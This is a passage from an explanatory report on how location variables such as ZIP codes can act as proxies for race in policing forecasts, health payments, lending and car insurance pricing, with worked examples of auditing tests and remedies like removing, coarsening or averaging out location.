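DUO's score used fixed rules, so the cases that inspectors found did not change how it worked. Predictive policing software, by contrast, learns from police records, so a bias in where officers look can affect where they look next.

Imagine two districts with the same amount of drug dealing. Police have ten patrols, and each patrol discovers two offences a week wherever it goes. In the first week, six patrols go to District A and four to District B, perhaps out of habit. What happens next depends on how the police use the records:

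| How police assign patrols after the first week | Offences recorded in A and B, week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to last week's records | 12 and 8 | 12 and 8 | 12 and 8 |
| All to the district with more records | 12 and 8 | 20 and 0 | 20 and 0 |
| In proportion to last week's records, with 40 extra reports from victims in each district | 52 and 48 | 50.4 and 49.6 | 50.1 and 49.9 |

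Under the first rule, the original imbalance never goes away. Under the second, a small difference sends every patrol to District A, and the lack of records from District B then seems to confirm that it has no crime. In the third row, victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, and their reports gradually cancel out the initial bias.

The loop should therefore be strongest for offences such as drug possession, which rarely have a victim who calls the police. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran drug crime records from Oakland, California, through an algorithm published by the makers of PredPol, a leading predictive policing program. According to The Markup, the software would have sent patrols disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac also estimated drug use from survey data and found that it was spread much more evenly across the city than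 the drug crimes in police records.

The survey measured offending independently of where officers had patrolled, which most studies of policing cannot do. But the study was a simulation, and drug records are close to a worst case. The same software might perform better on burglaries, because many victims report them to claim on their insurance.

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) describes more than 5.9 million real predictions that PredPol sent to US police forces between 2018 and 2021. Reporters found them on an unsecured server. Neighbourhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and richer, and many went years without one.

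The Markup (2021) compared the number of predictions in each census block group with the race and income of its residents across 38 jurisdictions. In 20 of them, most white residents lived in block groups that had fewer predictions than the median or none at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven.

Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, published jointly with The Markup, covers several places, including Elgin, a suburb of Chicago. The Elgin neighbourhoods with the most predictions had twice the city's average share of low-income residents and more than double its share of Latino residents. They had no families earning $200,000 a year or more. The deputy police chief called the result "policing bias-by-proxy", and the department has stopped using the software.

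These figures show which areas the forecasts pointed to, but they don't explain why. Unlike Lum and Isaac, the reporters had no independent measure of crime to compare with the forecasts. If residents of poorer areas suffer more burglaries and report them, an accurate forecast would also point to those areas. The Markup found that Black people had higher arrest rates than white people in 90 percent of the 29 police agencies for which it had figures, but arrests also depend on where police patrol.

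Phillip Atiba Solomon, who co-founded the Center for Policing Equity, is quoted in the Center's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* as arguing that crime data measure only reports of crime. In the third row of the table, the bias disappears because victims in both districts report equally often. But if people in District B don't trust the police and report half as many crimes, the software will keep sending more patrols to District A.

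The loop can also reverse. If extra patrols in a district deter burglars, recorded burglaries there will fall, and the software will send some of the patrols elsewhere. Officers may also ignore the forecasts, in which case a biased map changes nothing. Whether extra patrols harm residents depends on what the officers do. A shopkeeper who keeps getting robbed may welcome them, but a teenager whom officers stop every week will not.

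### Health payments and the Area Deprivation Index

Governments also use location to direct help to people who need it. The Area Deprivation Index ranks small areas of the United States by combining 17 census measures of income, education, employment and housing. In 2023, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began using the index in ACO REACH, a scheme that gives groups of doctors and hospitals a budget for their patients' care. Medicare gave larger budgets to groups with many patients in deprived areas and smaller budgets to those with many in better-off areas.

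In this case, officials wanted location to act as a proxy for poverty, but it often failed to. In 2023, the health researchers David Rehkopf and Robert Phillips argued in *Health Affairs* that the index gave far too much weight to home values. Stephen Petterson traced the problem to the way the index adds up measures in different units without first putting them on a common scale. Home values differ between areas by hundreds of thousands of dollars, while poverty rates differ by tens of percentage points, so home values can outweigh all the other measures.

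A simplified index with two measures shows the effect. Suppose it adds 0.1 points for each percentage point of poverty and subtracts 1 point for every $10,000 of the typical home's value:

| Area | Poverty rate | Typical home value | Deprivation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| City neighbourhood | 35% | $600,000 | 3.5 − 60 = −56.5 |
| Small town | 15% | $100,000 | 1.5 − 10 = −8.5 |

A higher score means more deprivation, so the small town ranks as much more deprived, even though its poverty rate is less than half as high. Dividing each measure by its standard deviation before adding the measures would make the result independent of their units.

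High home values are especially misleading where most poor people rent. A tenant in the Bronx gains nothing when the building next door sells for more, and may pay higher rent. But the rising price makes the neighbourhood look less deprived, which could reduce the budget of the clinic that treats the tenant.

The index predicts some health outcomes, including how often patients return to hospital, so it has some use in planning care. But an index that predicts hospital visits nationally can still miss poor people in expensive cities. Medicare revised its formula for 2024 to compare areas within the same state as well as nationally, and to account for whether each patient received a federal low-income subsidy.

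## How can an auditor tell whether a location variable is acting as a proxy?

An auditor can often show that a location variable reveals race, but it is harder to show that a model uses the variable for that reason. Testing for proxy use requires access to the model, and sometimes to its code. An auditor with only a list of decisions can map where they differ, though the result may depend on how the auditor draws the map. Auditors rarely know people's race. They usually estimate it from names and addresses, which is a problem when the address is the input they are testing.

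### How revealing is the variable?

Auditors often measure a variable's capacity to act as a proxy with a correlation or with *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Sharma cites interviews in which people who run fairness programmes at lenders said they kept "green and yellow and red lists for variables" and that regulators had given them no concrete guidance on where to set the boundaries between the lists.

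Both measures are averages over the whole population, so they can miss a small area that reveals a lot about its residents. In the region with a hundred ZIP codes, only one of them mostly Black, ZIP code explains less than 7 percent of the variation in who is Black and removes only 5 percent of the uncertainty. An auditor might well put ZIP code on the green list, even though that one area is 90 percent Black.

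Sharma's test, published in November 2026, looks for the most revealing part of a variable instead. It flags an input if a group's share among people with some value, or range of values, reaches a threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's *base rate*, its share of the whole population, and B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires, expressed as a multiplier on the odds. If a group makes up 20 percent of the population, the odds that a random person belongs to it are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. With B = 19, the odds have to reach 19 × 0.25 = 4.75, which is a probability of 4.75 / 5.75 = 0.826. The test would flag ZIP code if the group made up at least 82.6 percent of any one ZIP code.

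The threshold depends on the base rate because a fixed one would make proxies for small groups almost impossible to find. With a fixed threshold of 95 percent, an area would have to multiply the odds by 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but by about 614 for a group that makes up 3 percent. Sharma keeps B the same and lets the threshold move:

| Group's share of the population | Share needed in one area when B = 19 |
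|---|---|
| 3% | 37% |
| 20% | 82.6% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 80% | 98.7% |

In the region of a hundred ZIP codes, the threshold for Black residents would be about 70 percent, so the hundredth ZIP code would cause the test to flag the ZIP code variable.

Sharma compared the test with older measures on artificial data. In one case, a group was concentrated in a narrow band in the middle of a variable's range and made up about 90 percent of the people there. The correlation was only 0.02, and the AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Mutual information detected the band, with a score of 0.147, but was only 0.014 for a rare value that was just as revealing, so it would be hard to choose one cutoff that worked for both.

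None of the paper's experiments uses ZIP codes. Sharma works at the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods, so an independent test on real addresses would be valuable. Chance results are a bigger problem when location is divided into thousands of small areas. If a group makes up 20 percent of all applicants and a ZIP code has only three applicants, the chance that all three belong to the group is 0.8 percent. Among 1,000 such ZIP codes, about eight would reach 100 percent by chance. Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval, which would remove most of these false alarms but also make small, genuine enclaves harder to detect.

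The result also depends heavily on B, which Sharma leaves to the organisation running the test, so a lender that would rather not find proxies could set B high. Suppose half of a region's people live in ZIP codes that are 98 percent white and half in ZIP codes that are 73 percent white. A lender that favoured the whiter areas would favour white applicants. But with B = 19, the threshold is 99.1 percent for white residents and 76 percent for everyone else, so the test finds nothing. With B = 3, which Sharma uses in another experiment, the threshold for white residents falls to 95 percent and the test flags ZIP code.

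The test examines one input at a time, so it would also miss the proxy in the square city, where neither latitude nor longitude alone gives any information about a person's group, but the two combined identify it exactly.

### Does the model use it?

Datta and colleagues look inside a model for a step whose result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the final decision. In a lending model, this step might check whether the applicant lives in certain ZIP codes.

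Their measure of association runs from 0 to 1. Their measure of influence is the probability that a decision changes when the step's result for one person is replaced with the result for another person chosen at random. The table applies both measures to the hypothetical bank with two white and two Black ZIP codes, assuming equal populations. For the disguised rule, it also assumes that half of each group is interested in borrowing. Under that rule, the bank makes offers to interested people in the white ZIP codes and uninterested people in the Black ones.

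| Who gets an offer | Association between offers and race | Association between the ZIP code check and race | Influence of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the two white ZIP codes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| People in the two suburban ZIP codes, one white and one Black | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The disguised rule | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Datta and colleagues can catch the disguised rule because they examine the check separately from the offers.

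A high score requires association in both directions. In this example, a person's ZIP code reveals their race, but their race only narrows their ZIP code to two possibilities. The full ZIP code therefore scores 0.5, while a check that separates white areas from Black ones scores 1. Without this requirement, the test would treat the suburban rule as if it used race, just because its input could reveal race.

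Datta and colleagues' method requires the model's code, data on people's race and the company's cooperation. A company could evade it by spreading a proxy over many small steps, each with little influence. The researchers didn't test the method on location. In one experiment, they trained a decision tree to predict income without data on gender, and found that the tree first checked relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife".

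Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the idea to models that predict with a weighted sum of inputs. Instead of a step, they look for a *component*, which can include all, part or none of each input's contribution to the sum:

association = squared correlation between the component and the protected attribute

influence = variance of the component / variance of the model's predictions

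Researchers looked for proxies in a model that predicts violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities. After they removed the variables that measured race directly, the model had 90 inputs, mostly census statistics about each place. The single input most closely related to a community's racial make-up had an association of 0.73 with it. A component that combined 58 inputs had an association of 0.85, and its influence on the model's predictions was 0.34. A combination of neighbourhood statistics can therefore be a stronger proxy for race than any one of them.

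However, a high influence score doesn't always mean a large effect on anyone's prediction. Another component in the same model had an influence of 14.5, which means that it varied far more than the predictions did, but the rest of the model cancelled out most of that variation.

Yeom and colleagues also allow for what US law calls *business necessity*, a legitimate need that can justify a rule with unequal effects. The auditor names one input as exempt, though someone still has to decide whether it deserves the exemption. A component then passes the test if it stops being a proxy without that input and isn't much more closely associated with race than the exempt input is by itself. In a linear approximation of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, exempting gang membership left only very weak proxies for race. In the crime-rate model, exempting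 any single input made little difference, because related inputs could take its place.

These tests can't show why location influences a prediction. Yeom and colleagues' measures would give location in the lender's model for Northside and Southside a score of 0.36 for association and 1 for influence, whichever of the three histories is true.

An auditor who has the training data and everyone's race can test most directly for proxy use in the strict sense by retraining the model with race included. In the version of the example where Southside itself adds 1 point of risk, location's coefficient would fall from 4 to 1.

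The answer also depends on the definition of a proxy. Sharma describes a Federal Reserve definition that counts an input as a proxy only if its entire relationship with the outcome is explained by the protected attribute. Under that definition, location would not be a proxy here, even though three-quarters of its coefficient comes from the groups' different default rates.

### Do decisions differ from place to place?

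Outsiders often can't see the model, but they may have a list of its decisions. In *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues use such lists to find areas where approval rates differ from those elsewhere by more than chance would explain. Their likelihood-ratio test compares the explanation that everyone has the same chance of approval with the explanation that the chance differs inside and outside a particular area.

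For k approvals among n applicants, the best fit that a single approval rate can achieve is

ℓ(k, n) = k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n)

The score for an area is then

ℓ(inside) + ℓ(outside) − ℓ(everyone)

Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants. An area where it approves 50 of 100 scores 9.8, but an area where it approves 5 of 10 scores only 0.9, because chance could easily produce a rate that low among ten applicants.

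A search through thousands of areas will always turn up some high scores by chance. To account for this, the researchers keep every applicant's location fixed, assign approvals at random at the overall rate, and search the map again. They repeat this many times. If the highest score in the real data is higher than the highest score in almost every simulation, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The test was applied to 206,418 mortgage decisions that Bank of America made in 2021, 62 percent of which were approvals. On a grid of 100 by 50 cells, it flagged 59 cells. The strongest evidence came from a part of northern California where the bank approved 84 percent of almost 8,000 applicants. An older method gave more weight to tiny areas, such as a cell in Iowa where all five applicants were refused. Five refusals in a row would happen by chance about 0.8 percent of the time, so a map with thousands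 of cells could easily contain such a cell.

The test uses no data on race, income or credit history, so applicants in northern California may have had stronger finances. A flagged area is therefore a good place to start an investigation, but the flag is not evidence of proxy use.

The same method can compare errors instead of approvals, which makes differences between areas harder to justify. Sacharidis and colleagues trained a model to identify serious crimes in Los Angeles from police records. It correctly identified 58 percent of them across the city but only 51 percent in one part of Hollywood. Both figures cover only crimes that were in fact serious, so differences in seriousness can't explain this gap as easily as differences in applicants' finances could explain a gap in mortgage approvals.

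### Redrawing the boundaries

Any comparison between areas can change when somebody redraws their boundaries or uses larger or smaller units. Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem*. Imagine a town with four blocks and 100 loan applicants in each:

| Block | Black applicants | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| North-west | 50 | 40 |
| North-east | 90 | 60 |
| South-west | 10 | 60 |
| South-east | 50 | 80 |

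An auditor can combine the blocks into two districts in different ways:

| Boundary | District | Black share of applicants | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between north and south | North | 70% | 50% |
| | South | 30% | 70% |
| Between east and west | East | 70% | 70% |
| | West | 30% | 50% |

The same 400 lending decisions produce different gaps in approval rates depending on how the auditor draws the districts. The mostly Black district's approval rate is 20 points lower than the other district's with the north–south boundary, and 20 points higher with the east–west boundary. If the auditor instead pairs diagonally opposite blocks, both districts are half Black and have an approval rate of 60 percent.

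A company could exploit this by choosing the map that makes it look best. Sacharidis and colleagues reduce the risk by searching many overlapping areas. In one version, they tried squares of 20 sizes around 100 points and flagged 700 of the 2,000 squares. But a search can only find areas similar in shape to the ones it tries. A narrow neighbourhood along a railway line, for example, might never fill enough of a square to stand out.

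The best solution is to compare individual applicants rather than districts. The auditor needs to know each applicant's race to do this, because the town's figures don't show whether the lender approved the Black or the white applicants in each block.

### When the auditor has to estimate race

Federal regulators used estimates of borrowers' race in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally Bank, which had to pay $98 million. The case was controversial, partly because some studies had found that such estimates exaggerate racial gaps. Chen and colleagues worked out when the estimates do this.

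Auditors can assign each person to a single group if the estimated probability of belonging to it passes a cutoff, or they can count each person partly towards every group. Chen and colleagues tried both methods, estimating race from census tract alone, on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which they also had applicants' recorded race. Single labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and partial counting understated them.

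The single labels gave a wrong result because they captured only some Black applicants. The applicants labelled Black lived in heavily Black tracts, where Black applicants had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere. Black applicants in mixed or mostly white tracts got a different label or none. Raising the labelling cutoff from 50 to 90 percent increased the proportion of applicants without a label from 6.5 to 63 percent and made the overstatement larger.

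Partial counting misses differences in how neighbours are treated, so it underestimates the racial gap if a loan officer favours white applicants over Black applicants on the same street. It should work well for a model that uses only location, and badly where most of the discrimination happens within neighbourhoods.

An auditor who runs both methods can't assume that the true gap lies between the two estimates, even though it did in the mortgage data. In Chen and colleagues' example of a lender that favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, the true gap is 10 points, but partial counting gives 18.4 and single labels give 46.

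### A test with North Carolina voters

North Carolina's voter file contains names, addresses and self-reported race, so researchers can use it to check estimates of race. Xin and colleagues took 1,851,858 voters from the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters and assigned each one the average car insurance price for someone of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code. The prices were for drivers with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The researchers then estimated each voter's race from first name, surname and ZIP code, and used the most likely one as the label.

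| Group compared with white voters | Extra monthly cost, self-reported race | Extra monthly cost, estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 |

The estimates overstated the gap for Black voters by 29 percent and understated the other two gaps, so an auditor couldn't correct them by adjusting every result by the same percentage.

Two errors pulled the measured Black–white gap in opposite directions. Mislabelling mixes the groups, which tends to make a gap look smaller. About 22 percent of the voters labelled Black were white, and 32 percent of Black voters were labelled white. If the mislabelling had been unrelated to price within each racial group, people labelled Black would have paid an average of $2.08 more than voters who were actually white, and people labelled white would have paid $0.37 more, leaving a measured gap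 of only $1.71.

It was twice that because the errors were correlated with location. Estimates that use ZIP codes tend to assign people to the largest group in their area, so the estimated groups are more geographically separated than the real ones. In this study, the price also depends on where people live.

Controlling for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced the gap to $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with estimated race, so using estimated race still overstated the gap by about 30 percent.

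The study used quotes for a standard driver, not the premiums voters paid, so it measures errors in audits rather than discrimination by insurers. The data also suit partial counting, because neighbours of the same age and sex had the same price whatever their race. Xin and colleagues used only single labels.

Using estimated race also distorts Sharma's test. If a method gives every member of a group a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, an area where the group's true share is 95 percent will appear to have a share of only 86 percent. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but this correction assumes that the method makes the same errors everywhere. It fails when an auditor tests ZIP code against BISG estimates, because those estimates already use the person's place of residence, which makes the test partly circular.

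### Using surnames to correct the estimate

McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, found a way to recover some of the differences between neighbours. They assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and have the same recorded characteristics. Under this assumption, if people in the same place with the same characteristics but different surnames get different results, the reason must be that the surnames have different racial make-ups.

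For example, suppose two surnames are equally common in a neighbourhood. Black residents make up 80 percent of the people with one surname and 20 percent of those with the other, and everyone else is white. The lender approves 56 percent of people with the mostly Black surname and 74 percent of people with the mostly white one. If x is the approval rate for Black residents and y is the rate for white residents, then

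0.8x + 0.2y = 56%

0.2x + 0.8y = 74%

The solution is x = 50 percent and y = 80 percent, a gap of 30 points. Partial counting would give only 10.8.

McCartan and colleagues tested their method by estimating the gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters in North Carolina. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points. The most common way of using BISG gave 24.1, and the corrected method gave 48.5, which removed about 80 percent of the error. The correction helps a lot here because Black and white neighbours often belong to different parties. It would help much less in an audit of a model that treats neighbours alike.

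The correction is less credible if surname affects the outcome directly, as it would if a loan officer discriminated against certain names. It can also go wrong when a racial category combines groups with different surnames and incomes. For example, an Asian American called Gupta is likely to have a higher income than the average Asian American, so surname could predict loan approval even among Asian applicants in the same neighbourhood. McCartan and colleagues suggest addressing this with more detailed data on the origins of names.

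Xin and colleagues point to a way to avoid estimating people's race. A trusted third party could hold people's self-reported race, link it to an insurer's prices and report the price gap between racial groups without showing the insurer anyone's race.

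## What happens when location is removed, coarsened or adjusted?

Removing location from a model doesn't reliably close the gap between groups. Where location is a real risk factor, removing it also makes people in lower-risk areas pay for those in higher-risk ones. Using larger areas can have the same effect. Another approach is to train the model with race as an input, then average its predictions over race. This stops location from standing in for race, but a gap can remain if location itself affects the outcome. Most of the real-world evidence comes from car insurance in California and Michigan.

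### Removing location

Deleting the location column works only if the remaining inputs can't take its place. In the simulation based on Boston mortgage applications, clear differences between groups remained after the removal of race and its ten closest correlates. Deleting only one of the inputs that together reveal a person's group can even increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes an artificial dataset with two such inputs. When the researchers deleted one and retrained the model, their measure of discrimination rose from 14.0 to 24.8 percent. The remaining input still differed sharply between the groups.

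Removing location has another drawback if location affects risk directly. Suppose an insurer covers two territories of equal size, where claims average $200 and $400 per car. Without location, and ignoring overheads, it has to charge everyone $300. If the expensive territory is mostly Black, the racial gap in prices shrinks. But white drivers there get the same $100 subsidy as their Black neighbours, and Black drivers in the cheap territory help to pay for it. The insurer also has a new reason to avoid selling in the expensive territory, because it loses money on the average customer there.

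### California's limit on territory

In 1988, California voters passed Proposition 103, which requires car insurance premiums to depend mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. Insurers may still use territory, so the law limits location's role without removing it. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors*, there was no generally accepted way to measure a factor's weight, and the proposition didn't provide one.

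An insurer can make territory less important in its pricing in two ways, which affect city drivers differently. Suppose a safe driver pays $600 in a rural territory and $1,200 in a city. The insurer can "temper" territory by moving its factors closer together, so that the driver pays, say, $720 in the country and $960 in the city. Or it can "pump" the other factors by giving bigger discounts for safe driving and bigger surcharges for bad records. With an extra 10 percent discount, the safe driver would pay $540 in the country and $1,080 in the city. Pumping makes territory less important relative to driving record, but the city driver still pays twice as much as an otherwise identical rural driver.

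Consumer Watchdog, which campaigned for a stricter rule, says predictions of large rural premium increases assumed tempering. Insurers argued in court that eliminating territory would raise premiums for most good drivers (Insurance Journal, 2003). Consumer Watchdog cites a 1994 study by the state's insurance department that found no substantial increases for good drivers if territory stopped being the main factor. Both could be right, since giving territory less weight is a much smaller change than eliminating it. Territories with high premiums are not always poor, and insurers also warned that rural drivers would end up subsidising Beverly Hills and San Francisco.

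In 2006, California adopted stricter rules, which insurers had two years to phase in. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that the Automobile Club of Southern California expected premiums to fall for 88 percent of its customers and rise for about 12 percent. But that forecast included a separate 7 percent rate cut, so a driver whose premium rose by 5 percent because of the new weights would still have paid about 2 percent less overall. The insurance commissioner, John Garamendi, told the Los Angeles Times (2006) that insurers were profitable enough to absorb the change. If they did, shareholders would bear some of the cost instead of other drivers.

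These figures don't show what happened to the racial gap. ProPublica's study a decade later found price gaps at a smaller share of insurers in California than in Illinois, Missouri or Texas. California's limits may have helped, but it is hard to tell without a similar comparison from before 2006.

### Michigan's ban on ZIP codes

A 2019 Michigan law nominally went further, banning insurers from setting prices by ZIP code, credit score, education, occupation and several other personal characteristics. But it also allowed "automobile insurance risks" to be "grouped by territory" (The Markup, *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan*, 2024).

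After Michigan banned car insurers from using ZIP codes, Liberty Mutual switched to counties, which are much larger. Allstate, State Farm, Auto-Owners and Progressive drew their own maps with areas significantly smaller than a standard ZIP code, according to Bankrate's *Michigan car insurance reform bill promised fairer premiums*. The ban led these four companies to use a more precise location feature.

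The University of Michigan's Poverty Solutions initiative compared average premiums before and after the law took effect in 2020. Rosanes, in *Report finds Michigan auto insurance rates remain high despite reform law*, gives the figures:

| | 2019 | After the reform | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | $3,106 | $2,535 | −18% |
| Detroit | $6,314 | $5,146 | −18% |

The ZIP code ban probably didn't cause the fall. Poverty Solutions' *Despite cost dip, Michigan auto insurance still high with persistent racial disparities* (2021) notes that the same law stopped requiring drivers to buy unlimited injury cover and limited what medical providers could charge. By 2024, nearly 30 percent of drivers had chosen less injury cover, according to Bridge Michigan's *Did auto insurance overhaul help Michigan motorists*.

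Detroit's average premium was 2.03 times the state's both before and after the reform. If the ban had made insurers put much less weight on location, this ratio should have fallen, unless the changes in injury cover offset the drop.

For The Markup's *Michigan's Fair and Reasonable Reforms Allowed Car Insurers to Charge More* (2024), an insurance agent compared quotes for several Detroit residents at their own addresses and at addresses in mostly white suburbs. The Markup concluded that people in Black neighbourhoods still pay far more because of where they live. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences in claim costs, so it shows that location still affects prices after the ban, but not that Detroit's prices exceed the cost of its claims.

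### Using larger areas

Larger areas usually reveal less about race because they mix more people together. Merging Northside and Southside, for example, produces a single area that is half group A, so an address there reveals nothing about a person's group. The cost in accuracy depends on which areas the insurer merges. Imagine two cities, each with four areas of equal size:

| Area | First city: claims per car | First city: share of group A | Second city: claims per car | Second city: share of group A |
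|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 20% | $200 | 20% |
| 2 | $200 | 80% | $200 | 20% |
| 3 | $400 | 20% | $400 | 80% |
| 4 | $400 | 80% | $400 | 80% |

In the first city, an insurer can merge the two cheap areas and the two expensive ones. Each new territory is half group A, and prices still match average claims exactly. In the second city, the same merger produces one territory that is 20 percent group A and another that is 80 percent. To give both territories the same share of group A, the insurer has to mix cheap areas with expensive ones and charge everyone $300, which is $100 too much in the cheap areas and $100 too little in the expensive ones.

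Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*. If an insurer puts customers in the same price class exactly when they have the same expected cost, the classes are as similar in their mix of protected groups as they can be while every price still matches expected cost.

Hansen and colleagues also study surcharges and rebates that cancel out overall. In the second city, a $50 surcharge in the cheap areas and a $50 rebate in the expensive ones would cut the gap between the groups' average premiums from $120 to $60. In the first city, the same adjustments would not change the gap, because each territory contains equal numbers from both groups.

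### Drawing areas with fairness in view

Software can also choose the boundaries. In *Fair Spatial Indexing*, Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2023) start with a fine grid and train a model that uses each person's grid cell. They then compare the model's average prediction with the actual outcomes in different parts of the map. The difference is the *calibration error*. If a model predicts that 70 percent of people in an area will repay and only 60 percent do, the error is 10 percentage points.

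The algorithm cuts the map in two, then cuts each part again, alternating between horizontal and vertical lines. An ordinary version places each line so that half the people fall on each side. The fair version chooses the line that makes the two sides' total calibration errors as equal as possible. After the last cut, it replaces everyone's grid cell with their new area and retrains the model.

Shaham and colleagues tested their method on 1,153 school records from Los Angeles and 966 from Houston, mainly by predicting whether a school's average score on the ACT, a college admission test, reached 22. The method had much lower calibration error within neighbourhoods than ordinary cuts of the map or ZIP codes, with similar accuracy. Smaller areas made predictions more accurate for all the methods.

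Smaller areas tend to have larger calibration errors. Shaham and colleagues prove that, for a fixed model, dividing an area further cannot reduce the average error. If predictions are 10 points too high on one street and 10 points too low on the next, the errors cancel when both streets belong to the same area. Part of the improvement could therefore come from boundaries that hide errors by combining them.

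Fair spatial indexing doesn't use race, and its standard of fairness is that predictions are accurate on average in each neighbourhood. The race-blind predictions of 6 percent for Northside and 9 percent for Southside already fully meet that standard, even when the difference is due only to who lives there. The algorithm would therefore leave this proxy use in place.

### Averaging race out

Pope and Sydnor remedy proxy use by including race when training the model and neutralising it afterwards. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents essentially the same procedure for insurers.

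The first step is to train a model on data that include everyone's group, so that location no longer has to stand in for it. The second is to calculate what the model would predict for each customer as a member of every group, then average the results using the same weights for everyone. The usual weights are the groups' shares of the whole population:

averaged prediction = Σ (prediction for these inputs and group g) × P(g)

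A race-blind model in effect calculates the same sum, but weights each group by P(g | inputs) instead of P(g). It gives group A more weight in Southside because more of Southside's residents belong to A. Averaging with fixed weights removes this inference of group from location.

Suppose again that members of A default at a rate of 10 percent and members of B at 5 percent, whatever their address. Each group makes up half the population, so the averaged prediction in both neighbourhoods is

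0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 5% = 7.5%

Everyone now gets the same prediction, so the 1.8-point gap between the groups disappears, as does the gap between members of B in Southside and Northside. However, the lender overestimates defaults in Northside, where the true rate is 6 percent, and underestimates them in Southside, where it is 9 percent.

The gap doesn't disappear if place has a real effect. Suppose that living in Southside adds 1 point to everyone's risk. The averaged predictions are then 7.5 percent in Northside and 8.5 percent in Southside. Since 80 percent of A but only 20 percent of B lives in Southside, A's average prediction is 0.6 points higher than B's. A race-blind model would predict 6 percent in Northside and 10 percent in Southside, for a gap of 2.4 points between A and B.

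Averaging may still leave every loan decision unchanged. If the lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 8 percent, it rejects everyone from Southside and accepts everyone from Northside under either model.

There is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* describes the same researchers' study of a motor insurer's data. In that study, young members of one ethnic minority would pay more under standard pricing models than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices.

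### Where averaging runs into trouble

Averaged prices may not add up to the cost of the claims. Lindholm and colleagues show this with invented data on smoking and gender, in which women claim more often than men and 85 percent of smokers are women. Ignoring gender gives a claim rate of 0.229 for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers. Averaging over gender changes these rates to 0.200 and 0.184. The averaged rates predict 110.77 claims, but there were 112, so an insurer would lose money unless it adjusted the weights or raised prices overall.

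Segregation causes a more serious problem, because if nobody from group A lives in a neighbourhood, the data can't show how often members of A would default there. The lender has to either assume that the difference between the groups is the same as elsewhere or merge the neighbourhood with others. The method therefore has the least evidence in the most segregated places, where location also reveals the most about race.

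The lender also needs data on race. If it has to use BISG estimates, their errors could distort the coefficient that the method is supposed to correct.

Even with good data, training on race is legally risky in the United States. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) argue that courts would probably treat using race to make an algorithm fairer as "algorithmic affirmative action". Recent cases have moved towards barring formal numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. A defender of averaging could reply that, under this method, two applicants who differ only in race get the same score. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could even require companies to use models that isolate the predictive power of inputs other than the protected attribute.

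### Adjusting the input

Sharma proposes altering the revealing input before the model uses it. A second model, the adjuster, uses a person's other inputs to calculate an amount to add to or subtract from the revealing one. Training penalizes the adjuster if any range of the adjusted input still reveals who belongs to the protected group, and also for making large changes. The adjuster needs data on race only during training.

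Sharma used synthetic data to test adjusting inputs that strongly predicted the outcome but also revealed who belonged to a group making up 20 percent of the population. After adjustment, the group made up 24 to 45 percent of the most revealing range, compared with 83 to 95 percent before. Adjusting the inputs preserved 68 to 90 percent of the accuracy that removing them would have lost. For inputs that predicted the outcome only weakly, the figure ranged from 39 to 137 percent, mostly because removing them would have lost too little accuracy to measure the difference reliably.

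Sharma also used 2018 census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Low education partly revealed whether someone was in the census category "some other race". Removing education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjuster avoided 89 percent of that loss, whereas random noise that hid about as much information avoided 11 percent.

The method's advantage over noise may partly reflect a weakness. Suppose the input is a neighbourhood score and the adjuster subtracts 20 points for renters, so a renter's 80 becomes a 60. The final model also receives renter status, so it can learn to treat a renter's 60 like a homeowner's 80. A flexible enough model could undo the correction, because the correction depends only on inputs that the model also receives. Random noise is much harder to undo. Sharma's test wouldn't detect the reversal, because it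 examines the adjusted input by itself.

The adjuster would also need changes to work on addresses. Adding 20 to a ZIP code only gives the code for another place, which is no less revealing, so a lender would first have to replace the ZIP code with a numerical measure of the area, such as its median income.

Other methods use each person's race to adjust an input so that its distribution is the same in every group. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair*, warn that this can replace proxy discrimination with direct discrimination. In the Northside and Southside example, two next-door neighbours would get different location scores because one belongs to group A and the other to group B.

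### Accuracy, equal treatment and smaller gaps

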